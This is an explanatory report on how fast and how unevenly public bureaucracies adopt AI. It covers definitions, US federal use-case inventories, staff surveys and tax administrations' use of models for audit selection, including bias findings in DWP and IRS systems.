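# How fast and how unevenly public bureaucracies adopt AI

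## What counts as a public agency adopting AI?

Government use of artificial intelligence (AI) covers software that does work officials would otherwise do by reading, judging or writing, from estimating whether a benefit claim is fraudulent to drafting the decision on an appeal. Courts, tax offices, welfare agencies and immigration authorities all run such systems or have tried them. The oldest consist of "if-then" instructions, a style of programming that dominated AI research for decades after the 1950s. Programs that learn from data improved sharply in this century, and in 2022 ChatGPT brought software that writes fluent text to a mass public. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* gives this history and also notes an argument that if-then systems should not count as AI.

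How quickly agencies seem to have adopted AI depends on what counts as AI. An agency that automated its benefit calculations thirty years ago and bought a chatbot last year is a very early adopter if the older system counts, and a late one if only the chatbot does.

The term "automated decision system" avoids part of the dispute over what counts as AI, because it covers any software that makes or informs an official decision about a person, whether by fixed rules or by machine learning. It excludes many government uses of AI, such as spam filters and meeting transcription tools, and includes many systems that are not AI under stricter definitions.

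### One kind of task, three kinds of software

Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, depends on a claimant's monthly earnings. Software calculates the award using wage data from the tax authority. If two monthly pay packets fall in one assessment period, the software usually detects this and corrects the payment, as ministers explained in a parliamentary answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. When pay is irregular or an employer reports it in an unusual way, the software can miss the case and staff have to step in. According to another answer on Parallel Parliament, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, does not use machine learning to calculate entitlement to any benefit, and its calculation rules implement legislation.

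Rule-based automation is software that applies rules people wrote and does not learn from data. The same inputs always give the same result. An official can in principle trace a payment back to a line of the regulations, and a mistake in a rule affects every case the rule covers. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income, was an example.

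Machine learning derives its rules from past data. Developers typically give a program many earlier cases with known outcomes, and the program finds which combinations of features went with fraud. It can then score a new case. DWP uses a model like this on the same benefit to estimate the risk that a new claimant's request for an advance on their first payment is fraudulent. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), high-risk requests go to an employee along with a control group of other requests. The employee decides whether to pay without seeing a risk score or knowing that the model made the referral. The model is about three times as effective as random sampling at finding fraud risk.

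The same assessment also shows a weakness that hand-written rules do not have in this form. The model referred requests from some age groups more often than requests from people aged 35 to 44, yet those referrals were less likely to be correct. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while staff rejected an equivalent share of referrals from each group. DWP treated both patterns as inconsistencies that call for action. Its remedy is to retrain the model, which may have no single line of code to correct.

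Generative AI produces text, images or code. Nevada is using it in appeals over unemployment benefits, which are decided by a state employee called a referee. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), a tool from the state's partnership with Google compares the hearing transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision for the referee to verify. Verifying it can add 10 to 30 minutes, an agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent. State senator Skip Daly is less worried about the added time than about referees growing used to the tool: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." A language model's errors can differ from one draft to the next and still read well, whereas a wrong rule in a benefits calculator produces the same wrong sum each time.

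The families overlap, so a tool's place can depend on whether it is classified by its technology or its job. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* is the public record of a tool that reads about 25,000 scanned letters a day, flags writers who may be in danger and labels the other letters by topic. The tool runs on a language model, but it writes no replies and has no part in decisions on entitlement. DWP considered using hand-written text patterns to sort the letters instead.

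### Where governments draw the line

Official definitions of AI differ enough to change a count of adopters. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in its April 2025 memorandum to US federal agencies, excludes systems whose behaviour comes only from human-defined rules but treats no system as too simple to qualify. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also exclude software that merely executes rules people wrote. They include fraud detectors that learned from labelled transactions and some expert systems, which are programs that reason from knowledge specialists have encoded. But they exclude very basic statistical prediction, such as always forecasting the historical average. So a crude statistical predictor can count as AI under OMB's definition but not the Commission's, while the reverse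 may be true of an old medical expert system.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the federal directive covers any system, from simple rules to generative AI, that replaces or assists an official's judgement in a decision affecting someone's rights or interests. This includes a system that only summarises a client's file for the deciding officer, but not software that checks whether an applicant is 18 where the regulation plainly sets that age. The directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, and to older ones only after a significant modification.

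A record of AI adoption should include systems that predate generative AI. Most of the reversals that courts, auditors and journalists have documented concern these older systems, some of which use plain rules and some machine learning. A record limited to chatbots and drafting assistants would therefore show many adoptions and very few reversals. It would also misrepresent what agencies use now. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* analysed 200 use cases and found long-standing rules-based systems, selective use of machine learning and limited use of generative AI.

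It is much less clear how well the old endings predict new ones. Some causes carry over, since an unlawful policy is unlawful whatever applies it, and people keep their right to appeal. Other features differ. A debt calculator produces a letter with a sum that the recipient can dispute, whereas a drafting assistant helps produce a decision signed by an official, and the person affected may never learn that software was involved. An agency can also drop a chatbot subscription far more cheaply than a payment system that took years to build, and probably with less publicity. Older systems have also had longer to fail. Lawsuits and audits take years, so a lack of documented reversals among generative tools is weak evidence that those tools last.

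### From idea to retirement

Much confusion about the speed of adoption comes from mixing up the stages a system goes through. It begins as an idea and moves into design and development, or into procurement if the agency buys it. A pilot is a time-limited trial on part of the work, before a decision to deploy. Deployment is routine use in the agency's real work. A retired system is one that was on an official list but is no longer being developed or used. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the template for its public register of algorithmic tools, lists six phases, from idea to retired. US federal agencies use four: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired.

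The line between a pilot and an operational AI system is less clear than the labels suggest. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) counts a system as operational if an agency is actively authorising or using it, so an authorised tool with few users qualifies. OMB also exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, on conditions that include limited scale and duration and a sign-off by the agency's chief AI officer. This gives agencies some reason to keep calling a system a pilot. In Canada, a trial whose outputs help decide real people's cases counts as "in production", and the rules apply to it.

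Press accounts blur the stages further. In 2025 Route Fifty described the Nevada tool in the present tense, as part of how appeals now work. The Nevada Independent later wrote that the tool "would" review the hearing file.

Retirement is the hardest stage to see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the rules for the inventory of AI use cases that US agencies publish each year. Each use case is one entry whatever its size, so a scheduling aid and a national fraud model can each count as one. Agencies must mark a discontinued use case as retired in the next inventory and may delete it after that. The label covers both systems that agencies used for years and systems that never left development. It does not record whether a system was retired because of failure, a lawsuit, an expired contract or a better replacement.

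### Staff who use AI and agencies that use AI

A caseworker who pastes a letter into a chatbot to get a summary has adopted AI, but the welfare office may not have. Individual adoption means staff using AI tools at work, with or without their employer's approval. Organisational adoption means the agency provides AI or builds it into its procedures. Individual use needs no tender, can spread in weeks, and can start and stop quietly. Agencies usually respond with conduct rules. For example, DWP's *Artificial intelligence security policy* makes staff and contractors responsible for checking the accuracy of AI output and for being open about using AI tools.

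Organisational adoption is slower because more conditions have to be met. *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 studies, draws on consultations with 21 experts, and sorts the obstacles into technological, organisational and environmental ones. Poor data and weak governance are prominent among them. The paper also draws on the sociological idea that organisations copy one another under uncertainty. If that holds for AI, some agencies will launch projects because their peers have, whether or not they have a problem the software solves. This would raise the number of announcements more than the amount of work done.

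### Breadth, depth and the S-curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The sociologist Everett Rogers made the pattern famous in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). In the simplest version, the share of agencies using a technology, p, grows at the rate r × p × (1 − p/K), where r sets the speed and K is the share's eventual ceiling. Growth depends on having both users to learn from and non-users to persuade, so it is fastest when p is half of K. With r at 0.5 a year and a ceiling of 100%, going from 1% to 10% takes just under five years, and going from 10% to 90% takes just under nine.

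While p is small, the term in brackets in the formula is close to 1 whatever the ceiling is. A technology that will eventually reach 30% of agencies and one that will reach 90% therefore look almost identical in their early years, so forecasters cannot infer the ceiling from rapid early growth. The simple curve also only rises, so it leaves out agencies that stop using a technology. Rogers called this "discontinuance", and the record contains many abandoned systems.

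The quantity p can measure breadth, which is how many agencies use AI at all, or depth, which is how much of their work AI does. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) counts a country as a user if at least one area of its government uses AI. That measure can reach its maximum while AI still does very little of the government's work.

The depth of adoption is also hard to define, because a model can process many cases but change relatively few outcomes. DWP's Advances model is in live service and routinely scores requests, but it directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after it flagged them. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports these figures from a letter by the department's top official. Auditors had earlier put the potential loss at £100 million a year, and most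 of the fall since then came from other measures.

### Where the evidence comes from

Knowledge of all this rests on five kinds of source, and each has blind spots.

Official inventories and registers list systems one by one. The US inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it lets agencies report common office uses, such as drafting documents or generating code, once for the whole agency. The British register is compulsory only for central departments, though the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages other public bodies to use it. Even central departments have to list only tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect or deal directly with the public. Entries can also lag. In a freedom-of-information case before the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Department for Work and Pensions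 withheld details of tools, saying it intended to publish them later.

Staff surveys are the best way to measure AI adoption by individual employees, including use their managers do not know about. Their accuracy depends on who answers and how candidly. An employee who reports using AI in the past month may have used it for one email or for half a caseload.

Agency surveys collect answers from the organisation instead, which allows comparison between countries, but the person filling in the form may not know what every office uses. The OECD's survey does not include Germany or the United States, and the data behind its 2026 publication mostly stop at the end of 2024, so they are old for generative AI. Few governments could report any measure of impact.

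Audits examine a single programme in more depth than any survey. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), from Britain's public spending watchdog, separates the model DWP has deployed from those still in development and testing, a distinction that agencies' announcements often omit. But auditors focus on programmes with large budgets or known problems, and each audit covers only one point in time. Their categories can also leave out AI tools that an agency uses. The letter-scanning tool, which uses a machine-learning model, was in production by late November 2025, a month after that audit, but an audit of fraud and error would have had little reason to count it.

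Field trials compare work done with a tool to work done without it, as DWP does when it tests its model against a control group. They give the best evidence on whether a tool helps with a particular task. But many are short and rely on volunteers, who may be keener than their colleagues. A good result also doesn't show whether the agency kept the tool afterward.

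## How fast is AI use growing across government as a whole?

US federal agencies listed 710 AI use cases in their inventories for 2023 and 3,611 in those for 2025. This fivefold rise is hard to interpret because an entry can be anything from a plan to a system that handles thousands of cases a day, and agencies changed what they reported over those years. Outside the US, the evidence comes mainly from surveys of staff, one survey of British government bodies and a European collection of cases.

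### One year, two growth rates

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts growth in federal AI use cases at 105% for 2025. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts it at 69%. The estimates differ because they use different 2024 figures, though both use the same total for 2025.

Agencies had to submit their 2024 lists by 16 December that year. A day later, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) had 1,757 entries from 37 agencies. OMB kept adding lists as they arrived, and by 23 January 2025 the inventory had 2,133 entries from 41 agencies. The 376 added entries match the combined lists of four agencies that reported late: the Departments of Justice (240), Transportation (66) and Education (54), and the National Credit Union Administration (16). The increase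 to 3,611 is just over 105% from 1,757 and 69% from 2,133.

The lower figure is right. The 2025 total includes 314 entries from the Justice Department, and measuring growth from 1,757 counts all of them as new.

The trend also depends on which 2024 list is used. With the complete list, growth slowed from 200% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, but with the early list it slowed only from 147% to 105%. Some of the 2024 growth came from agencies that had not reported before, since only 21 sent lists in 2023, while Brookings counts 41 for 2025 and Government Executive counts 56. The longest list, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), grew more steadily, by 66% in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024), and by 65% in 2025.

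### NASA and the research rule

NASA listed 18 AI use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025. NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren attributed the rise to more comprehensive reporting, which now includes research and development. She said there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or its actual use of AI (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

Most of NASA's AI is research, so its total depends heavily on how OMB treats research projects. Under the 2024 rules, according to OMB's summary, agencies could leave out research and development unless the AI influenced decisions about individuals or had an approved agreement to move into operations. In 2025, OMB also required agencies to list research that aims to produce a particular application for their own use, and told them to "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure. The Government Accountability Office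 (GAO), which audits for Congress, reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that officials at NASA and the Department of Energy attributed a fall in their 2024 totals to a clarified definition of research.

Without NASA, the government's total rises from 2,115 to 3,186, or by 51%. Energy's list also jumped, from 79 entries to 340. Leaving out both agencies brings growth down to 40%, but that is probably too strict, since some of Energy's increase may be real. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the data, whether better reporting or new uses explained the rise, she said, "It's probably both and also NASA." About 50% growth in a year is a fairer estimate than either headline figure, and it is still quick.

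Other inconsistencies inflate the count in some places and lower it in others. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI use cases, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. The inventories also omit AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, brought into agencies, and they give little weight to office chatbots. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that over three quarters of the major agencies had each given at least one big chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A rollout that large may add only one line to an agency's inventory, so the inventories probably miss much of the fastest growth in use.

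### What the entries contain

Brookings found that nearly 60% of the 2025 entries with a stated stage were pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage. FedScoop reports that roughly 9% were retired. If both figures apply to the same set of entries, about three in ten were in routine use. HHS's detailed figures for 2024 are similar: of its 271 entries, 104 were in operation, 116 were still at the idea, purchase or development stage, 35 were in testing or implementation, and 16 were retired.

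Brookings takes the large share of early-stage projects as a sign of rapid growth, but it could also mean that pilots are piling up without moving to later stages. Telling which would require following each project from one year's inventory to the next. OMB left the identification numbers out of the consolidated 2023 and 2024 lists, so Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, which it could do for just over 1,000 of them.

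Entries with serious consequences for people grew more slowly than the total. Agencies listed 351 rights- or safety-impacting use cases in 2024 and 445 high-impact ones in 2025, a rise of 27%. Between the two counts, the Trump administration narrowed the label from AI that controls or significantly influences an outcome to AI that is a principal basis for one. This may explain part of the slower growth, since 32 of the entries Brookings could match lost the label and eight gained it. More than 85% of the high-impact systems already deployed lacked some of the required information about their safeguards.

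Growth has also been concentrated in large agencies. Five of them have accounted for over half of all entries in each of the three years. The average agency with more than 15,000 employees listed 211 use cases in 2025, up from 114. Midsize agencies averaged 48, up from 32, and small ones five, up from four. The large agencies' share of the total rose from 69% to 76%, partly because of NASA's reporting. Without NASA, it rose from 69% to about 73%. A large department has more offices that can each file an entry, so these counts can't be used to tell whether its staff rely on AI more than the staff of a small commission.

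### Generative AI from a low base

GAO compared the 2023 and 2024 AI inventories of 11 agencies and checked with them which entries used generative AI. Those entries rose from 32 to 282, while all others rose 54%, from 539 to 828. Nearly half of the added entries were therefore generative.

The ninefold rise describes active adopters better than typical agencies, because GAO chose agencies that were already reporting generative AI. Many of the 282 entries were also not yet in use. For 84 of them, an agency had only recorded a need and rough requirements, and another 75 were still being bought or developed. The remaining 123 included tools in testing and tools already retired, so fewer than 123 were in operation. GAO also found duplicates and empty fields in the inventories, though it judged them good enough for a general overview.

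About 61% of the generative entries supported internal work, such as improving written communications and finding information. Government services accounted for 15%. Early use of generative AI in these agencies was therefore mostly in work that the public does not see.

### What public employees report

Staff surveys cover the informal use that inventories leave out. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries: 999 in the UK, 950 in the United States, 845 in South Africa and 568 across seven EU countries. Most of the team works at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Respondents answered separately whether they had used several kinds of AI at work and whether their organisation had adopted it.

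| Region | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | just over 50% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| EU (seven countries) | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% |

Everywhere, staff were ahead of their employers in using AI, and the gap was widest in the EU. The paper attributes this to procurement, old computer systems and internal rules, which staff can bypass by using a consumer chatbot. In the UK, the share of public workers using generative AI rose from 22% in the team's 2023 survey to 55% about sixteen months later.

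These numbers are much less certain than the pattern they show. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and its members may well be keener on technology than their colleagues. The researchers used an English questionnaire in every country and did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce. Only 59 respondents were from France. The headline figures also include people who have stopped using AI. Across the whole sample, 74% had used some form of AI at work, but 11% had since given it up.

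Teachers account for a good deal of the EU gap between personal use of AI and reported adoption by organisations. Four in ten EU respondents worked in education, where 86% had used AI but only 22% said their organisation had adopted it. Among British respondents in legislation and governance, who are closer to what most people mean by officials, 51% had used AI and 42% reported adoption by their organisation. These groups are small, with perhaps 80 people in the British one. Respondents also may not know about every AI system their employer runs, especially a fraud model at head office, so the 19% figure is not the share of EU organisations that use AI.

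Most use is shallow. More than 70% of generative AI users wrote emails with it, and in every profession they used it least for direct work with the public.

In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, Makridis reports that 43% of American public employees surveyed by the polling and consulting firm Gallup in the last quarter of 2025 used AI at work at least a few times a year. Months earlier, 74% of the Americans in the Turing survey said they had used some form of AI in their jobs. The Turing survey counted former users and asked separately about less familiar kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a 31-point gap. Much of the gap is probably due to the kind of person who joins Prolific.

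Gallup finds that slightly more public than private employees use AI at all (43% against 41%), but fewer use it daily or several times a week (21% against 25%). These figures understate how far government lags, because a larger share of its jobs are office jobs, where AI is easiest to use. In finance, 40% of employees use it that often. Among public employees, 37% say their organisation has a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector.

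Gallup also found that public sector AI use rose from 17% in spring 2023 to 28% a year later and 43% eighteen months after that. Use grew by about 11 percentage points a year at first and then by 10. On a simple S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, growth should still be speeding up at these levels, so a ceiling of around 60% would fit the three readings better. But three readings are too few to establish the ceiling, and better tools could raise it.

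Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) is easy to confuse with the Turing survey because it also covers ten countries, has over 3,300 respondents and reports that 74% of public servants use AI. The matching figures are a coincidence, since the countries only partly overlap and the two teams asked different questions. Public First's survey, conducted in November and December 2025, found that only 18% of respondents thought their governments used AI very effectively. It ranks Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India in the top group, and Germany, France and Japan in the most cautious one.

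That ranking is a poor guide to how much AI a government uses. According to Public First's *Methodology*, the score averages five measures built from staff answers on enthusiasm, training, permission, access to tools and how far AI fits into daily work, so a country with optimistic officials can outrank one whose agencies run more AI systems. Public First had about 300 respondents per country, all from panels whose members opt in to paid surveys. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of up to nearly six percentage points.

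### Counting organisations in Britain and Europe

The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) surveyed organisations instead of staff. Of the 87 British government bodies that responded, 37% had deployed AI, and they reported 74 deployed use cases. Another 37% had not deployed AI but were piloting or planning it. Including bodies that had already deployed AI, 70% had pilots or plans, typically four each. The figures describe autumn 2023, and only 21% of the bodies had an AI strategy (Horton, 2024).

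This survey is the strongest evidence that adoption is slow, because the question was about actual deployment and nearly every body that received it responded. But it is three years old and was done when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Without a second round, we can't calculate a growth rate, and the many pilots of 2023 could since have been deployed or abandoned.

The European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch is larger but much harder to interpret. *Adoption of AI, Blockchain and other emerging technologies* (Brizuela, Montino and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,295 AI cases that the Watch had gathered by June 2024. About half came from national administrations and a third from local ones. Only 3% involved adjudication, the category for deciding individual cases. By June 2026 the collection held more than 200 generative AI cases, according to *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026)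 by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

Those totals are almost no use for measuring speed. Staff find cases in national lists, research, news stories and answers to their own survey, so the collection grows when they look harder as well as when governments do more. The Joint Research Centre (2023) warned in its slides that the data do not allow comparisons between countries. At that point 38% of the AI cases were in use, 58% were planned, in development or in pilots, and 4% were no longer in use. That is close to the American split, but collecting cases from the news probably overcounts launches relative to quiet closures.

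### Which measures support "fast"?

| Measure | Change over time | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in US inventories (Brookings) | Up 69% in 2025, or about 50% without NASA | Fast growth in projects, with most not yet in routine use |
| Generative AI entries in 11 US agencies (GAO) | 32 to 282 in a year | Very fast growth in plans and trials |
| UK public workers using generative AI (Esnaashari and colleagues) | 22% to 55%, 2023 to 2025 | Fast individual adoption, though the level is probably too high |
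| US public employees using AI (Makridis) | 17% to 43%, 2023 to 2025 | Fast individual adoption, about level with business, but less frequent |
| Workers who say their organisation has adopted AI (Esnaashari and colleagues) | One date only | Employers well behind their staff |
| UK government bodies with AI deployed (National Audit Office) | One date only | Slow organisational adoption as of 2023 |
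| Adoption Index (Public First) | One date only | Staff attitudes and working conditions, with little on speed |
| Tech Watch cases (Brizuela and colleagues) | No reliable trend | Neither |

Several of the organisations behind these numbers benefit from particular findings. The clearest case is the Adoption Index, which Google sponsored and Public First produced for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The index recommends that governments move to cloud infrastructure and write procurement rules that favour cloud-based AI products, which Google sells. Its main message, that staff are eager while governments lag, is also the most useful one for a supplier.

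Gallup advises employers on management, and its article on public sector AI ends by urging stronger support from leaders. The Turing survey lists a pattrn.ai affiliation for two of its five authors, which may be a similar but smaller commercial interest. OMB compiles the US inventory and enforces the president's instruction to speed up adoption, so agencies have a reason to submit long lists. The Commission runs Tech Watch partly to encourage innovation in public administration. The two audit bodies sell nothing and answer to legislatures, though auditors tend to look for problems.

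An interest in the result does not make a figure wrong, and the gap between eager staff and slower employers also appears in the Turing survey and, more mildly, in Gallup's data on AI strategies. There is much less support for the ranking of countries. The Turing survey's low figure for adoption by EU employers is consistent with the index's description of France and Germany as cautious, but that figure is based on only 150 respondents in those two countries. None of the other surveys can be used to check the results for Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India.

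## Why did tax administrations adopt AI early?

Tax is one of the few areas of government with international data on AI use that go back far enough to show a trend. According to the OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), 9% of the tax administrations surveyed used AI in 2016, 30% in 2018 and 69% in 2023. The survey covers fewer than 60 administrations, so these percentages correspond to five, 17 and 40 of them. Another 24% were implementing AI in 2023, and only four administrations had not started. That year, 37% of the British government bodies that responded to a National Audit Office survey had deployed AI.

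The series comes from a questionnaire that the OECD runs with the IMF and three regional bodies. Tax authorities fill it in themselves, and nobody formally validates the answers. An authority with one small model counts the same as one that scores every return it receives. Some of the rise probably comes from authorities relabeling existing tools as AI. In 2018, 72% of the administrations already used data science tools while only 30% reported using AI, and statistical risk scoring is hard to distinguish from machine learning.

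### Why other figures are lower

*Harnessing AI and data for tax administration*, by Mittra, Siwale and colleagues, reports that 48.5% of tax administrations use AI. The figure comes from the OECD's *Inventory of Tax Technology Initiatives*, a database of more than 100 national tax authorities, many of them in poorer countries. The OECD's *Tax Administration Digitalisation and Digital Transformation Initiatives* uses the same database but covers only the 54 members of the OECD's Forum on Tax Administration, which includes most large economies. More than 70% of these members use AI. If the 48.5% covers about 100 authorities, only around a quarter of those outside the Forum use it.

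The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* found "relatively less use" of AI in tax than in public services or justice, which seems to contradict early adoption by tax administrations. But it counted how many of 200 use cases fell into each of 11 government functions. If nearly every tax authority runs the same few kinds of model, tax will have few use cases despite a high share of adopters. The publication suggests that tax is a narrow function, and adds that rules on tax data hold adoption back.

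The OECD puts the use of AI at 74% for detecting evasion and fraud and 64% for assessing risk. These appear to be shares of the 39 Forum members that use AI, because both percentages match whole numbers of authorities only with that base. If so, about 54% of all 54 members use AI to detect fraud and 46% use it to assess risk. Bloomberg Law's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025) gives a different figure, 79%, which covers the AI users among the OECD's 38 member countries.

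Tax bodies have no single definition of AI either, according to *AI and Taxpayer Rights* (Owens, Stern and colleagues, 2026), and the rules on what counts as AI can change even within one country. US agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in their 2023 AI inventories but not in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026), an audit of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Regression is a standard statistical method and an obvious choice for scoring tax returns.

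### How a model selects returns for audit

Like DWP's model for benefit advances, an audit-selection model uses machine learning. It learns from old audits, for which the authority knows whether the auditor changed the tax due. The features might include deductions as a share of income, or the gap between the income a person declared and the income that employers and banks reported. The model scores new returns, and the authority works down the list from the highest score until it runs out of auditors. GAO found that with most of the IRS's compliance tools, an official reviews the score and decides whether to open an audit.

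How well a model selects returns for audit depends on both the model and the base rate, the share of all returns that are wrong. Suppose 100,000 people file returns, and the model flags 54% of the wrong returns and mistakenly flags 4% of the correct ones. Auditors then check every flagged return.

| | 10% of returns are wrong | 1% of returns are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong returns flagged | 5,400 of 10,000 | 540 of 1,000 |
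| Correct returns flagged (wasted audits) | 3,600 of 90,000 | 3,960 of 99,000 |
| Precision (share of audits that find an error) | 60% | 12% |
| Precision if the authority picked at random | 10% | 1% |

In the first case, 9,000 random audits would have found 900 wrong returns, and the same number chosen by the model finds 5,400. The model still wastes 3,600 audits on correct returns and misses 4,600 wrong ones. In the second case, it distinguishes wrong returns from correct ones equally well, but 88% of its audits are wasted because there are so many more correct returns to misjudge. Even so, its audits find wrong returns at 12 times the rate of random audits, compared with six times in the first case. A tax authority can therefore have a very useful model and still send auditors mostly to people whose returns are correct.

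The 60% in the example is close to real audit results. In 40 jurisdictions with data, an average of 59.8% of audits led to a correction in 2023, up only slightly from 57.4% in 2018. Over the same years, the share of authorities using AI more than doubled, and the extra tax that audits raised fell from 4.0% to 3.0% of collections.

The OECD suggests that better services and the deterrent effect of more data may have led taxpayers to make fewer errors. If so, auditors needed better selection just to keep their hit rate steady. Another possibility is that machine learning adds little to the scoring methods tax authorities already had. The averages are consistent with both explanations, and they include audits that no model selected.

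### Why the setting suits AI

Tax authorities have an unusual amount of machine-readable data. The OECD reported in November 2025 that taxpayers filed close to 90% of personal income tax returns, 96% of company returns and 99% of VAT returns electronically in 2023. Nearly half of the surveyed authorities also require some businesses to use electronic invoices that go to the authority. In an April 2026 article, the OECD called AI a natural extension of the work of such data-rich institutions.

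Having the data is not enough, though. Mittra and colleagues describe a study of Uganda's VAT returns, which found that buyers and sellers had reported different values for their transactions in 79% of the monthly records compared. The tax authority had not noticed the discrepancies. In a separate survey by Mittra and colleagues, 27% of Commonwealth tax authorities had a specialised AI or big data team. A shortage of analysts probably explains part of the gap between Forum members and other tax administrations.

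Tax audits also give clear feedback. An audit ends with a sum of money or with no change, so developers can compare the model's predictions with what auditors found. Many other official decisions are harder to check. It's hard to say afterwards, for example, whether a judge's sentence was the right one. But auditors learn only about the returns they examine, so if a model never picks a certain kind of return, its developers won't find out that it was wrong to ignore it. Some random audits can reveal these mistakes, but they cost money because most of them find nothing.

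Tax administrations also adopted AI early because their staff were under pressure. According to the OECD, about 60% of administrations report falling staff numbers, and the population and labour force per employee grew by around 15% between 2014 and 2023.

Finally, a person is usually involved between the score and any penalty. If the model wrongly flags a return, the authority conducts an unnecessary audit, but the taxpayer can produce records to show that the return was right. An imperfect model is therefore tolerable, which it would not be if the score alone determined the tax bill. Not every action has this protection, and the OECD notes that authorities use automated rules to deny some claims or send letters. Human involvement also did not prevent the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in a programme run by a tax authority. Audits also burden taxpayers, even when they end with no change.

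### Unequal audits in the United States

That burden has fallen unequally. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues from Stanford, the US Treasury and other institutions estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so its selection methods could not use it directly, and the researchers had to infer it from names and places of residence. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

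The team then simulated other ways of choosing which of these claimants to audit. Selecting the returns with the most unreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants. Selecting returns to limit audits that end in no change tended to raise those rates, as did focusing on wrongly claimed credits instead of all unreported tax.

This matters for the worked example above, because the no-change rate is the share of wasted audits. A $300 error and a $30,000 error count equally towards precision. An agency that judges its model by precision will favour errors that are easy to confirm, and a wrongly claimed credit is often easier to confirm than hidden business income. So the choice of what the model maximises can produce a racial gap even when race is not in the data.

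The IRS largely accepted the finding. Daniel Werfel, then its commissioner, wrote to the Senate in May 2023 that the agency's own early research pointed to the same conclusion. That September he announced a substantial cut in postal audits aimed at the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits. The agency could change which taxpayers it pursued faster than it could rebuild its models. The IRS needs research staff to find out whether the gap has narrowed, and it lost many of them in 2025.

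### What deployed systems have achieved

Detecting fraud is the most common use of AI in tax, but most of the published results come from customer service. The digital assistant of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, had 5.48 million interactions in 2024, and 62% of them ended without the person being passed on to an adviser. Mittra and colleagues repeat these figures from HMRC. The 62% is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because it can include people who gave up on the chatbot.

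South Korea's tax service launched a telephone helpline with AI voice recognition in 2024. It says it answered 98% of calls that year, up from 26% in 2023, and that the virtual assistant handled about 74% of the answered calls. It also says it answered about 2.5 times as many calls as in 2023. If these figures are right, incoming calls fell by about a third, perhaps because fewer people had to redial.

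Other results are narrower and easier to believe. Ireland's tax authority used to ask people to categorize their online queries, and they chose correctly less than 65% of the time. Software now sorts the queries with 97% accuracy, and the queries reach the right official more than a day sooner on average. Japan's tax agency uses a model to predict when people who owe tax are likely to answer the phone. Its response rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than without AI. All these numbers come from the tax authorities, which chose the examples they sent to the OECD.

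Image analysis is the best-known enforcement tool. Greece compares satellite pictures to find undeclared buildings and swimming pools, according to Bloomberg Law. France's tax authority announced in 2022 that similar software had found more than 20,000 undeclared pools in nine départements, worth about €10 million in tax. Pools suit the method because they are easy to see from above and officials can check each match against the property register.

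Results for fraud models are scarcer, partly because agencies don't want to reveal what triggers an audit. At the IRS, 65 of the 126 use cases on the internal list were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

### The IRS after the staff cuts

The number of AI use cases at the IRS roughly tripled between June 2022 and June 2025, to 126. The agency had reported only 10 in August 2022, but GAO found that it had started 84 of the 126 since June 2022, so about 42 were older, including two from 2008. Of the 126, 77 were still in development. GAO also found AI tools for building criminal cases that were missing from the list.

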